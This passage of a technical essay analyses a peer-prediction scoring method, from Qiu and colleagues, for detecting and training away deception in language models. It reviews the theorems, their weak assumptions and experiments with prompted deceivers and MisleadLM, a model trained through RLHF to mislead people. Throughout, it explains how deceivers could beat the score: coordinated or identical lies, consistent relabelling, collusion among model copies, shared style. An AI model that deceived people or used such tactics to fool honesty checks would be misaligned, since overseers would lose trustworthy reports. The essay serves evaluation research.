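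To prove that honest answering is an equilibrium, Qiu and colleagues suppose that one participant changes its answers while everyone else stays honest. The expert takes the changed answer at face value, so it makes the forecast that would be right for a different private answer. The participant's average loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the right forecast and the wrong one. This measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is never negative. For the inspector who has seen "bad", the loss is the difference between +0.037 and −0.036, or about 0.073.

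The comparison with other equilibria uses the *data processing inequality*, the general rule behind the hospital example: misreporting can't increase mutual information. In any equilibrium, the expert interprets the reports correctly, whatever the participants are doing, because its own reward depends on this. Each participant's average score is then the mutual information between its reports and the others'. Neither the source nor the target can raise this by altering its answers. If all the inspectors always say "good", for example, no report helps to predict another, so they all score zero. The 2005 scheme of Miller and colleagues lacked this protection.

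The theorem's guarantee of the maximum payoff holds only for the participants, although it is stated for "any agent". An expert earns about −1.13 per comparison when the inspectors are honest, but 0, the most it can earn, when they always say "good". Schoenebeck and Yu deal with this conflict by subtracting three times the score of the initial forecast from the source's payment. The source can't influence the initial forecast, so her incentives don't change, but her payment and the expert's now add up to twice the information gained. Qiu and colleagues drop the factor of three because they want a steadier score for comparing models. The conflict matters little while the experts stay fixed, but it would matter if developers trained experts and participants together, which Qiu and colleagues list as a future direction.

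The theorem also doesn't show that training will make a model honest, because a population that starts out deceptive may settle into a different equilibrium.

### The score rewards information that others share

Schoenebeck and Yu prove the stronger result that an honest participant would strictly lose by changing its answers. Their proof needs the extra condition that any two different private answers from the source lead to different forecasts of the target, for at least some of the things the expert might know. Qiu and colleagues don't assume this, so their theorem guarantees only that lying doesn't earn a higher score than honesty.

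The condition fails when a participant knows something that has no bearing on what the others will say. Suppose one inspector has the factory's only X-ray machine and finds a crack unrelated to anything her colleagues can notice. Mentioning the crack doesn't help the expert predict what they will say, so the inspector earns the same either way. Qiu and colleagues raise this problem in their slides. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something, but they describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

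Their paper also explains the method by saying that a well-informed source can help the expert to predict a less informed target, but that a poorly informed source can't help it to predict a better informed one. This is a reasonable description of two people predicting each other, but the score is symmetric, like mutual information:

P(target's answer | source's answer) / P(target's answer) = P(source's answer | target's answer) / P(source's answer)

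The source earns the logarithm of the left side, and the target would earn the logarithm of the right side if they swapped roles. An expert with consistent probabilities therefore gives both members of a pair the same score on every question, so they always tie if they are the only two participants.

Participants still have an incentive to be honest, because lying lowers the liar's expected score. But it lowers the honest partner's expected score by the same amount, so the scorer can't tell from the scores which of the two lied. With three or more participants, the honest ones also help to predict one another, so a lone liar can score lower than they do. Qiu and colleagues report that small experts can often pick out the honest model even when there are only two, so real experts must differ from the theorem's ideal expert in some way that makes this possible.

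### An expert with the wrong starting point

The common prior is the least realistic premise. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes call it a significant obstacle to using the original method. Qiu and colleagues call it the biggest barrier to applying their own method, since developers may train models on different data.

In the factory example, a wrong estimate by the expert can make lying score better than honesty. Suppose the expert has the right figure for the inspectors' accuracy but puts the share of bad products at half, when it is only a tenth. It then assigns equal probability to "good" and "bad" as the target's report. A source's report of "good" raises the probability it assigns to "good" from 50% to 68%. An inspector who has seen "bad" still expects most of her colleagues to say "good", which the expert no longer predicts in advance. Her expected score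 is therefore −0.156 if she is honest and +0.018 if she lies.

A smaller mistake is enough to reverse the incentive. When the expert estimates that a quarter of products are bad, lying already scores slightly higher than honesty, even though her colleagues are all honest and the expert sincerely reports its own probabilities. The score favours the more common answer because the expert doesn't know how common it is.

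Rewarding the expert for accuracy doesn't remove this problem, since its sincere beliefs may still be wrong. Qiu and colleagues say that the expert can be much weaker than the participants. In one sense the theory supports this, since the expert in the factory never sees a product and doesn't know which ones are bad. But it must know what each report implies about the others. Theorem 1 assumes that it knows this exactly, so the theorem doesn't explain why very small experts performed well in experiments.

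Schoenebeck and Yu considered replacing the expert with a learning algorithm. In the version of their mechanism that Qiu and colleagues use, the algorithm must be able to improve its forecast using a single source's report. Schoenebeck and Yu also have a version that rewards the target instead, according to how much the probability of his report rises between the two forecasts. They think this may work better with a learning algorithm, because the later forecast can draw on many participants' reports and only has to be better than the earlier one.

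They also warn that an algorithm may need the question as input, not just the ratings. For example, two people might agree about dramas and disagree about comedies, so an algorithm given only their ratings can't tell what one person's rating implies about the other's. Qiu and colleagues' prompt includes the question, so their expert may be able to make such distinctions.

### An expert that learns the participants' habits

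An expert could also go wrong by continuing to assume honesty after the participants have stopped being honest. Suppose it keeps using the probabilities in the table while all the inspectors say "bad" about every product. Each comparison then earns +0.392, about 29 times the average for honesty. No inspector can gain by switching to "good", which would earn −0.184. The problem of empty answers returns because the expert no longer interprets the reports correctly.

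If the expert learns what the inspectors are doing, it becomes certain that the target will say "bad" with or without the source's report, and everyone scores zero. The past questions in Qiu and colleagues' prompt should help the expert learn this, because a target who always gives the same answer will have done so in all three examples.

But learning the participants' habits also helps some liars. Suppose one inspector reports the opposite of everything she sees, while her colleagues are honest. If the expert treats her reports as honest, she averages about −0.054 per comparison. If it has learned that her "good" means "bad", it can translate her reports back and predict her colleagues as well as it could from the truth. She then averages 0.0135, the same as an honest inspector.

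The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because it holds the expert's interpretation fixed while one participant deviates. This is the usual way to define an equilibrium, and it makes sense for a single unexpected lie. It fits less well when a participant lies all the time and the expert sees examples of its past answers before each prediction. Three examples may be too few for a small model to spot the pattern, but a better expert would be more likely to spot it and would then give the liar a higher score.

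This is most serious for yes/no questions, where a liar has only one wrong answer to give. Suppose instead that a question has four equally likely options and that both the source and the target always know the right one. An honest source raises the probability of the honest target's answer from 1/4 to 1, which earns ln 4, or about 1.39. A source who picks one of the three wrong options at random still rules out one option for an expert who knows this habit. That raises the probability of the target's answer from 1/4 to only 1/3, which earns about 0.29. But a liar who always names the next option in the list, and says A when the answer is D, still earns 1.39 if the expert knows the pattern.

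The effect of a lie therefore depends on whether the expert can work back from it to the truth. A liar who improvises a different falsehood each time reveals less about the truth than one who follows a fixed rule. A written answer can be wrong in many ways, so a convincing falsehood will usually lose some of the information in the honest answer, though it may keep some.

### When everyone relabels the answers

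The same reasoning applies to a whole population. If all the inspectors reverse their reports and the expert knows it, an inspector who has seen "bad" and says "good" expects a score of +0.037. If she alone tells the truth, the expert misreads her report and she expects −0.036. Her incentives are the same as in the honest factory, except that "good" and "bad" are swapped.

Schoenebeck and Yu call this a *permutation equilibrium*, in which each participant relabels the answers according to a one-to-one rule. They prove that, as long as different answers imply different forecasts, only such relabellings preserve all the mutual information. Merging two answers into one or adding random noise reduces it. In the factory, reversing every answer is therefore the only lie that doesn't lower the score.

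The participants needn't all follow the same rule. Half of the inspectors could reverse their reports while the other half told the truth, and all of them would earn 0.0135 on average, as long as the expert knew which ones were reversing. Because the participants don't need a shared plan, reversed reports are a more realistic worry here than under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

No payment rule can fix this without further information. Schoenebeck and Yu cite a proof by Kong and Schoenebeck that a mechanism that doesn't know the common prior can't pay strictly more for honest reports than for relabelled ones. Schoenebeck and Yu regard relabelling equilibria as unnatural and point out that they take as much effort as honesty. This is a good answer for lazy workers, who gain nothing by doing the work and then disguising the results, but a weaker one for a deceptive AI system, which may work out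 the truth in order to conceal it.

### Large pools and differing priors

Theorem 2 is Qiu and colleagues' own contribution, and it does not require a common prior. They assume instead that each participant and expert draws its prior independently from the same population of priors. One expert may overestimate how common bad products are and another may underestimate it, but with enough experts these errors should largely cancel out.

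The theorem requires a small change to the algorithm, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose one expert gives the target's answer a probability of 50% and another gives it 0.1%. The average of their logarithms is −3.8, mostly because of the second expert. Their average probability is about 25%, and its logarithm is −1.4, so one badly mistaken expert has less influence after the change.

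The guarantee is approximate. If everyone else is honest, no participant or expert can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. There is also a small probability δ that the draw of priors is unlucky and the guarantee fails. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't compare honesty with other equilibria. It requires the number of experts *m* and the number of participants *n* each to be at least

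(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how far one participant's answer can shift the log-probability of another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ in the log-probability they assign to the same answer.

Qiu and colleagues don't put numbers into this formula. Suppose a question has four options, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and I₀ and L₀ are both 2.5. One answer can then change the probability of another by a factor of at most 12, and two priors can disagree by at most the same factor. The formula gives 800 × ln 130, or about 3,900 participants and as many experts, and using all of them would take about 59 billion comparisons for a single question. In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four participants and one expert.

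Written answers require far more participants and experts. One set of possible answers that Qiu and colleagues give as an example is every string of fewer than 1,024 characters in ASCII, a standard set of 128 characters. There are so many of these strings that the formula requires about 4 million participants and 4 million experts, even with the other values unchanged. Those values would also have to be larger, since two priors can easily differ by much more than a factor of 12 in the probability they assign to the exact wording of a paragraph.

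An ε of 0.1 is also loose. An honest inspector in the factory earns 0.0135 per comparison on average, so the theorem would still allow a lie to gain seven times that much. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement for four options to about 51,000 participants and as many experts.

The formula may itself be too low. In the appendix, Qiu and colleagues' proof refers to a term in the theorem's condition that doesn't appear in the theorem as stated:

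(16L₀/ε²) × log(L₀/ε² + 1/δ)

The appendix version divides by the square of ε. With the same values as before, it gives about 22,000 instead of 3,900. The proof relies on *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of many independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. Halving the error under this inequality usually takes four times as many draws, which fits the appendix version. In the main-text version, it takes only slightly more than twice as many. The inequality also normally squares the range of the draws, which neither version does, so the real requirement could be higher still.

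More models would help only if they had the right mixture of priors. The theorem assumes that experts and participants come from the same population, but the method's main attraction is that the experts can be far smaller than the participants. If small models share a mistaken idea of how large models answer, adding more small models won't remove the error. The four participants in the training experiment were also copies of one model with different instructions, so they were not independent draws. Qiu and colleagues found that the scores identified honest participants better as they added participants and experts, and they take this as support for Theorem 2. The trend is consistent with the theorem, but the populations were far too small for its guarantee to apply.

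## What it would mean to measure only similarity to the majority

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues consider whether honest answers score higher because they resemble one another and most participants are honest, in which case "peer prediction basically evaluates an answer's similarity with the majority". To rule this out, they suggest either drawing participants from different model families or using equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants.

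These changes deal with different problems, because "similarity with the majority" can mean three things. The score might favour the opinion most participants hold. It might favour answers written in the same style as most others. Or it might favour honesty only while most participants are honest.

### Opinion, style and numbers

Suppose ten students answer the rolling-circle question and nine believe the circle turns 3 times. If all ten write what they believe, everyone is honest but the majority is wrong. A score that favoured the majority opinion would then penalise the one student who is right, and having more honest participants wouldn't help her.

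With a well-informed expert, the predictability score measures more than similarity to the majority. The inspector who saw "bad" scored better by reporting it, though most of her colleagues had seen "good". Schoenebeck and Yu wanted their mechanism to reward people for honesty "even if they believe the other agents will disagree with them". But the score does favour majority opinion when the expert doesn't know which answers are common, as when the expert wrongly thought that half of the factory's products were bad. The expert's ignorance causes this problem, and changing the number of deceivers doesn't test for it.

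Style is harder to rule out, because the expert has to predict the target's whole text. Two copies of one model tend to choose the same method, order the steps in the same way and use the same stock phrases. One copy's answer can therefore help the expert to predict the other's, whatever either of them concludes. Small effects add up over a long answer. If the source's style multiplies the probability of each of 400 tokens by 1.01, the source gains about 4 points. Revealing which of four equally likely options the target will choose is worth only ln 4, or about 1.4. (The conclusion also affects the reasoning that leads up to it, so its full effect on the score can be larger.)

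The expert can already see some of the target's habits in the target's past answers, but it can still learn from the source which method suits the new question. The way Qiu and colleagues prepared the answers may also have created a common style. They asked deceptive participants for false but extremely convincing answers, then had a model delete caveats, hints of falsehood and gibberish. If only the deceptive answers were edited this way, they could have ended up with a similar tone.

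Drawing participants from different model families reduces shared style but doesn't change the proportion of deceivers. Using equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants sets that proportion at half, but the effect on shared style depends on which participants have that style in common.

### Counting the credits

A short calculation makes the worry about numbers exact. Suppose that there are *h* honest participants and *k* deceptive ones, and call what a source earns from one target its *credit*. Averaged over many questions:

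- *a* is the credit an honest source earns on an honest target.
- *b* is the credit a deceptive source earns on a deceptive target.
- *c* is the credit when one is honest and the other deceptive. It is the same in both directions if the expert's probabilities are consistent, because the score is symmetric.

Leaving out comparisons of a participant with itself, each honest participant earns a total of (*h* − 1)*a* + *kc*, and each deceptive one earns (*k* − 1)*b* + *hc*. The honest participant therefore leads by

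(*h* − 1)*a* − (*k* − 1)*b* − (*h* − *k*)*c*

If lies resemble each other as much as honest answers do, *a* equals *b* and the lead becomes (*h* − *k*)(*a* − *c*). As long as *a* is greater than *c*, the larger side wins, whether it is honest or lying. This is the case that Qiu and colleagues worry about.

Lies may be less alike, however. Suppose a question has four options, honest participants all choose the right one, and each deceiver picks one of the three wrong ones at random. A source earns 1 if its conclusion matches the target's and 0.1 if it doesn't, because shared wording and method still help a little. Honest participants always match each other, so *a* is 1. They never match a deceiver, so *c* is 0.1. Two deceivers match a third of the time, so *b* is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 0.4.

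The table compares these scattered lies with two other cases, with *a* still at 1 and *c* at 0.1. In the last column, the deceivers have agreed on both an answer and its wording, so their answers predict each other even better than honest answers do.

| Participants | Honest lead | Scattered lies (*b* = 0.4) | Lies as alike as honest answers (*b* = 1) | Agreed lie (*b* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
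| 3 honest, 1 deceptive | 2(*a* − *c*) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 honest, 2 deceptive | *a* − *b* | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 honest, 3 deceptive | 2(*c* − *b*) | −0.6 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| 1 honest, 1 deceptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single deceiver has no other deceiver to match, so *b* drops out of the first row. An experiment with three honest participants and one deceiver therefore can't show whether the score favours honesty or just the larger side. With *m* participants on each side, the honest participants' lead is (*m* − 1)(*a* − *b*). Neither side gains from its size, and honest participants score higher if honest answers predict each other better than lies do.

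One honest participant can beat three deceivers only if *c* exceeds *b*, meaning that a lie is easier to predict from the truth than from another lie. This can happen if the expert's predictions account for who is lying and how. In the four-option example, an honest answer lets such an expert rule out one option for a deceiver, so *c* is about 0.29. One deceiver's random choice barely helps predict another's, so *b* is about 0.02. The lone honest participant then leads by about 0.54. An expert that simply predicts matching answers would rank the same participant last.

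The formula also shows when style matters. A style common to all participants adds the same amount to *a*, *b* and *c*, so it cancels out. If honest participants share one style and deceivers share another, and this adds *s* to both *a* and *b*, the lead changes by (*h* − *k*)*s*. This helps the larger side and has no effect when the sides are equal in size. But if the deceivers' style is more uniform than the honest participants' style, it gives them an advantage even at equal numbers. Family resemblance cancels out if each family has one honest and one deceptive participant, because everyone's only relative is then on the other side.

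With only one participant on each side, the lead is zero for any values of *a*, *b* and *c*. Qiu and colleagues' experts can often tell the honest participant from the deceptive one in such a pair, which a majority vote can't do. The honest source must therefore get more credit for helping to predict the deceptive target than the deceptive source gets for the reverse. This difference would favour honesty even without an honest majority or similarity among honest answers. It could reflect the information an honest answer gives the expert, but it could also have a trivial cause, such as length. If deceptive answers are longer, the honest source has more tokens on which to improve the expert's predictions.

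### Whether one participant should lie

The lead compares different participants in the same run. A counterfactual comparison asks instead whether one participant would score better by changing its own report while the others keep theirs. If a share *p* of its peers are honest, it earns an average of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* by being honest and *pc* + (1 − *p*)*b* by lying. When *a* and *b* are both greater than *c*, honesty pays if

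*p* > (*b* − *c*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *c*))

When *a* equals *b*, the threshold is one half, so honesty scores better than lying only when most peers are honest. The threshold falls to one quarter for the scattered lies in the table. It rises to 0.55 for the agreed lie, so a narrow honest majority isn't enough.

Scores can rank deceivers above an honest participant even when any one deceiver would score higher by becoming honest. When three of four participants are deceivers and their lies are scattered, the honest participant averages 0.1 per comparison and each deceiver averages 0.3. Yet any one deceiver would raise its average to 0.4 by becoming honest, because a third of its peers are honest, which is above the threshold of a quarter.

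Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) draw a similar distinction in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, arguing that a mechanism should be judged on whether its rewards are fair after the fact as well as on whether it withstands strategic reporting. The distinction matters for training because Qiu and colleagues' theorems are about the incentive, while their training method uses the ranking. In the example with three deceivers, the honest answer could at best tie for first, so training would tend to reinforce the lies.

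If participants can change their strategies over time, the threshold also affects which strategies they end up using. *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) models populations that gradually shift towards strategies that earn above-average rewards. It measures honesty's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting mixtures of strategies from which everyone eventually becomes honest. When there are only two strategies, the threshold is the edge of this basin.

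In one example, there are two equally common kinds of item, and people recognise one correctly 80% of the time and the other 90%. Under output agreement, two honest people match 75% of the time. An honest person matches someone who always gives the more common answer 55% of the time, and two people who always give that answer match every time. With these figures, the formula gives a threshold of 69%, so honesty scores better only if more than 69% of the others are honest. This fits the simulations, in which populations that began at least half honest could still end up all giving the same fixed answer.

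*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* describes a similar drift under output agreement when people have graded impressions, such as how good an essay is, but can only report "high" or "low". Unless their cut-off is exactly at a balance point, they misreport more and more until they all say the same thing.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, fixed answers earn nothing, so *b* and *c* are zero, which makes the threshold zero. Shnayder and his co-authors accordingly found that every mixture of honest people and people giving fixed answers moved towards honesty. In models based on real course grades, correlated agreement did best. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, a family of learning methods leads to honest reporting under correlated agreement.

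These results are good evidence that the need for an honest majority depends on the scoring rule. They are weaker evidence about deception, because a deceiver who knows the truth has many more options than the 2016 simulations covered. The simulations mostly tested strategies that a lazy or careless marker might use: giving a fixed grade, merging neighbouring grades, or marking everything one grade too high or too low. Shnayder and his co-authors left out strategies that swap the answers around, which they considered unnatural.

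### Many lies or one agreed lie

The advantage of scattered lies depends on how often two deceivers tell the same lie. Suppose, as in the four-option example, that the expert rewards only matching conclusions, apart from the small credit everyone gets, and that honest participants always agree. If two deceivers match with probability *m*, the threshold is *m*/(1 + *m*). With four options, *m* is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. With a hundred equally likely wrong answers, it is about 1%.

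But some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others. A deceiver asked about the rolling circle will probably say 3. If 60% of deceivers say 3 and the rest all give different answers, *m* is 0.36 and the threshold is 26%. Honest participants may also disagree with one another. If any two of them match only half the time, the threshold rises to 42%, even if none of them matches a deceiver. The advantage is therefore weakest on hard questions with a tempting wrong answer, which human graders are also likely to get wrong.

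Suppose the deceivers agree on one lie. They can also agree on its wording, while honest participants explain the truth in their own words, so *b* can exceed *a*. If the deceivers reuse a script, the expert may learn to expect it, and a target who is already predictable yields little credit. If they agree on a new lie for each question, their past answers are less useful to the expert for predicting the next one.

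Participants can settle on the same answer without communicating, as the workers in the Halloween experiment did with "gummy bears". Copies of one model given the same deceptive instruction may well invent the same falsehood. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but not several who collude. In their slides, they suggest making collusion harder by using a large, varied group that might include people as well as models. This would help against copies of one model, but less against deceivers who can all work out which wrong answer is the most tempting.

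### Knowing what nobody else knows

In most of the examples so far, honest participants have had similar things to report. The inspector with the X-ray machine gained nothing by reporting her discovery because none of her peers had anything similar to report. Someone whose knowledge is rare but not unique is better off, as another small calculation shows.

Suppose the obvious answer is correct for half of all questions, and everyone gives it. The other half contain a trick, like the one in the rolling circle question. Each participant has a 20% chance of noticing the trick and giving the right answer, and otherwise gives the obvious one in good faith. The expert knows these figures but can't tell which questions contain a trick.

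A participant who notices the trick expects 80% of her peers to disagree with her. If she gives the right answer, the expert learns that the question contains a trick and raises the estimated chance that a peer will give the right answer from 10% to 20%. Her expected score is +0.044. If she gives the obvious answer instead, the expert lowers that estimate to about 9%, and her expected score is −0.014. She therefore expects to score higher by answering honestly, even though she is in a small minority.

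The incentive to be honest shrinks as the knowledge becomes rarer. If each participant has only a 1% chance of noticing the trick, honesty is worth 0.002 more than giving the obvious answer. If nobody else can notice it, the difference is zero, and an expert that was even slightly wrong about how common each answer is could make lying more rewarding than honesty.

A participant who notices the trick can rank last even if honesty gave her the higher expected score before the others' answers were known. Suppose five participants each have a 20% chance of noticing the trick, and this time only one does. She averages −0.118 per comparison, while the four who were fooled average −0.020. A developer who trained on the ranking for that question would be training against the only correct answer.

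Even in a large and varied group, too few participants may share a piece of knowledge to give the right answer a high rank.

### Whether honesty may rely on lies being scattered

Using equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants in an experiment removes the advantage of being in the majority, but honest participants can still score higher. When there is one truth to report and many lies to choose from, honest answers resemble each other more than lies do. A sceptic could therefore say that the score still measures similarity.

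Honest participants agree more closely with each other than deceivers do because they are reporting the same facts, and peer prediction has always relied on this similarity. An experimenter could remove the advantage by making the deceivers agree just as closely. If the two groups were also equal in size, no scorer could tell them apart without outside information, so it would be unreasonable to expect peer prediction to do so.

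The method can therefore reasonably rely on deceivers telling different lies, but that condition can fail. Deceivers can overcome this disadvantage by choosing the same lie, just as an outnumbered deceiver can add copies of itself. Anyone who uses the method needs to consider how many convincing wrong answers a question has and how easily deceivers could settle on one. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so deceivers will agree on it without coordinating.

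## Tests that remove or reverse the honest majority

Qiu and colleagues trained a model in a population where honest participants outnumbered the deceiver three to one. Their other experiments test more directly whether the score depends on an honest majority. In those, they mixed model families, used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, gave the deceivers a majority, and included a model that had learned to mislead people without being told to.

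The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from algebra to law, taken from existing tests. Participants answered in free text, even when the original question was multiple choice. Every question had an answer key, but the scoring never used it. The keys were used only to measure accuracy.

### Repairing a deceptive model

The training experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Qiu and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters as the participants.

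Llama answered 50.8% of the questions correctly before the deceptive training. The longer that training lasted, the more accuracy it lost:

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Best accuracy after peer prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.9% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

According to the paper's abstract, the training recovers "most of the drop", which slightly overstates a recovery of between a half and five-eighths. Still, the reward came from a very small model that had not been trained for the job. Training on an LLM judge's grades recovered less, even when the judge was Mistral 7B, which is about 50 times larger than the peer prediction expert.

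Accuracy levelled off after about 3,200 steps and barely changed when training continued to 6,400. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score withstands optimization pressure, the tendency of training to find and exploit flaws in a reward. But this was a mild test, because they had chosen all the pairs before training began. The model couldn't try new answers and discover which lies scored well, as a model can in ordinary RLHF.

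The answers in the pairs came from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, only one of which was told to deceive. With three honest participants and one deceiver, the honest lead is 2(*a* − *c*), where *a* is the credit one honest participant earns on another and *c* is the credit between an honest participant and a deceiver. The credit between two deceivers, *b*, does not affect the lead. The deceiver would therefore lose even under a score that measured only resemblance to the majority.

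A developer who has three honest copies of a model also has little need to repair a fourth. The experiment does show that a tiny expert can pick out the odd answer among long pieces of writing well enough to be useful for training.

### Telling liars from honest participants

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores expose deception. The participants in each experiment were all copies of one model, either Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 2 27B. Some copies were prompted to be honest and others to deceive. The experts were two SmolLM models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and four Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion. The capability gap ranged from about 0.3, where the expert was larger than the participants, to 200.

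They used a *logistic regression* to convert each score into a probability that the participant was honest, and measured success by its *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Someone who ignored the scores and always said 50% would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693.

Peer prediction did better as the capability gap between the expert and the participants widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. LLM judges did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. SmolLM-135M was more useful as a peer prediction expert than Qwen2.5-7B was as a judge.

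A regression tested on the same answers it was fitted to can't do worse than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693, because it can always ignore the score. A higher loss means either that the pattern failed to carry over to other answers, or that the method had to treat a high grade as a sign of honesty when it was really a sign of deception. The deceivers were told to write extremely convincing answers, and these may work best on a judge that knows a little about the subject. A judge that knows almost nothing can be useless because it grades honest and deceptive answers alike too highly. SmolLM-360M gave both kinds of Llama answer average grades above 9 out of 10 in every subject.

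The comparison is not quite even, though, because the judge grades one answer at a time, from 1 to 10, while the peer prediction expert also uses the other participants' answers. A judge that saw all the answers together might also notice an answer that differed from the rest, so part of peer prediction's advantage could come from seeing more answers.

The separation is also modest for single answers. No method brought the loss much below 0.5 for the participants with 27 billion parameters, which is about the loss from always giving the correct label a probability of 60%. This separation may be enough to tell which of two models is more honest over thousands of questions, but it is not enough to decide whether a particular answer is a lie.

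Qiu and colleagues found that the loss fell as they increased the number of participants from 2 to 16. Some of this drop would occur under almost any scoring method, because averaging over more comparisons reduces noise. Combining the predictions of several experts tended to beat the best expert in the group, but only by a few hundredths on a measure that runs up to 1. This worked best when they weighted each expert in inverse proportion to its size. With other weights, a larger group could do worse than its best member. They had to know which participants were honest to find the best weights, and a developer using the method on an unknown model wouldn't have that information.

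### Three families in equal numbers

In all of those experiments, the honest participants were copies of one model and could have scored well because they write alike. Qiu and colleagues therefore used models from three families: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model took part once with the honest prompt and once with the deceptive one, giving three honest participants and three deceivers.

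This design controls for both family style and an honest majority. Family resemblance cancels out, and each honest participant has two honest peers and three deceptive ones. The honest lead is 2(*a* − *b*), so honest participants score higher only if honest answers from different families predict each other better than lies from different families do.

One regression tested whether the scores separated all the honest answers from all the deceptive ones, whichever model wrote them. Three others each compared a single model's honest answers with its deceptive ones. These single-model comparisons are more convincing because an honest Gemma and a deceptive Gemma have the same knowledge and general habits. In the pooled regression, a strong deceptive model could outscore a weak honest one just by writing better answers.

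Qiu and colleagues report that weak experts detected deception well in experiments that mixed model families, as they did among copies of one model. This is the study's best evidence against the simple version of the worry, that peer prediction only rewards agreement with an honest majority, because the honest side had no advantage in numbers and no family style of its own.

It did have its own prompt, however. The three deceptive participants shared one instruction, and the editing that removed their caveats may have given their answers the same confident tone, which would raise *b* and make the test harder for the honest side. But if the honest answers kept their caveats, they may have shared a cautious tone, which would raise *a* and make the test easier. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

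A better control would ask the honest participants for true but extremely convincing answers, edit everyone's answers in the same way, and give each deceiver a different instruction. Without this control, the experiment shows only that the score separates answers written under different prompts. Most of the difference between those answers is presumably honesty, since the prompts differ mainly in whether they ask for the truth, but the answers also differ in tone and length.

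### Deception that nobody asked for

Qiu and colleagues also tested a mix of model families, with three honest models and one deceiver. Because most of these models are honest, success can't show whether the method needs an honest majority, but it does show that the honest participants needn't be copies of each other. The loss also needs more careful interpretation in such a population. Always predicting a 75% chance of honesty, regardless of the scores, would give a loss of 0.56. So unless the regression gives the two groups equal weight, a loss of 0.6 would be worse than ignoring the scores.

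Lying on instruction may also be a poor stand-in for the deception that developers worry about. To test a more realistic case, Qiu and colleagues used MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through RLHF in research by Wen and colleagues. Weak experts again identified it well among participants from different families.

This removes the worry about the deceptive prompt but raises others. MisleadLM was trained differently from the honest models, so its answers may have differed in style or reflected less knowledge, and either could lower its score. Comparing it with the same model before RLHF would help separate these explanations. MisleadLM may also have come to accept some of its own misleading answers. Those answers would be wrong but honest in the sense used here, so a low score for them would not be a penalty for deception.

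### One, two or three deceivers out of four

The most direct test of whether peer prediction depends on an honest majority is to keep the participants the same and change how many of them lie. Qiu and colleagues did this with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, making one, two or three of them deceptive. They used two experts of very different sizes, Mistral 7B and SmolLM-360M, and the experts disagreed.

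| Deceivers out of four | Honest lead | With Mistral 7B as expert | With SmolLM-360M as expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2(*a* − *c*) | Honest participants score higher | Honest participants score higher |
| 2 | *a* − *b* | Deceivers score higher | Honest participants score higher |
| 3 | 2(*c* − *b*) | Deceivers score higher | Mixed results |

With Mistral 7B, the scores favoured honesty only when honest participants were in the majority. With two or three deceivers, a high score indicated lying. Taken alone, this half of the experiment suggests that the method rewards agreement with the majority.

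But with two honest and two deceptive participants, neither side is larger, so a score that depended only on the number of allies would have produced a tie. Instead, the deceivers scored higher. Under the formula's assumptions, this means that *b* was greater than *a*, so lies helped Mistral 7B predict other lies more than honest answers helped it predict other honest answers. This is worse than a dependence on the majority, because when *b* exceeds *a*, even a narrow honest majority may not be enough for honest answers to score higher.

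The deceivers were copies of one model given the same instruction, so they could easily have produced the same convincing falsehood and described it in the same way. This was less likely in the mixed-family experiment, because Llama and Gemma may tend to produce different lies.

The same kind of population gave a different result when SmolLM-360M was the expert. With two honest participants and two deceivers, the honest participants scored higher, so *a* was greater than *b*. With three deceivers, the regressions gave conflicting results about which side scored higher, so *b* and *c* were probably close.

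Qiu and colleagues also used this smaller expert to calculate what a participant would have scored if it alone had switched to deception. Overall, honesty scored higher for every mixture they tried, including three deceivers out of four.

The two comparisons are reasonably consistent. When *b* and *c* are nearly equal, the share of honest peers that a participant needs before honesty pays is close to zero. If all of a participant's peers lie, whether honesty pays depends on whether *c* is greater than *b*. The actual scores do not settle this, while the counterfactual scores tend to favour honesty. Differences between experts, subjects and directions of prediction could easily explain the gap.

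However, training depends on how the answers are ranked. With three deceivers, SmolLM-360M's scores gave participants an incentive to be honest but didn't reliably rank the honest answer first. A developer who trained on the highest-scoring answers from that population would sometimes train on deceptive ones.

### Why a weaker expert might do better

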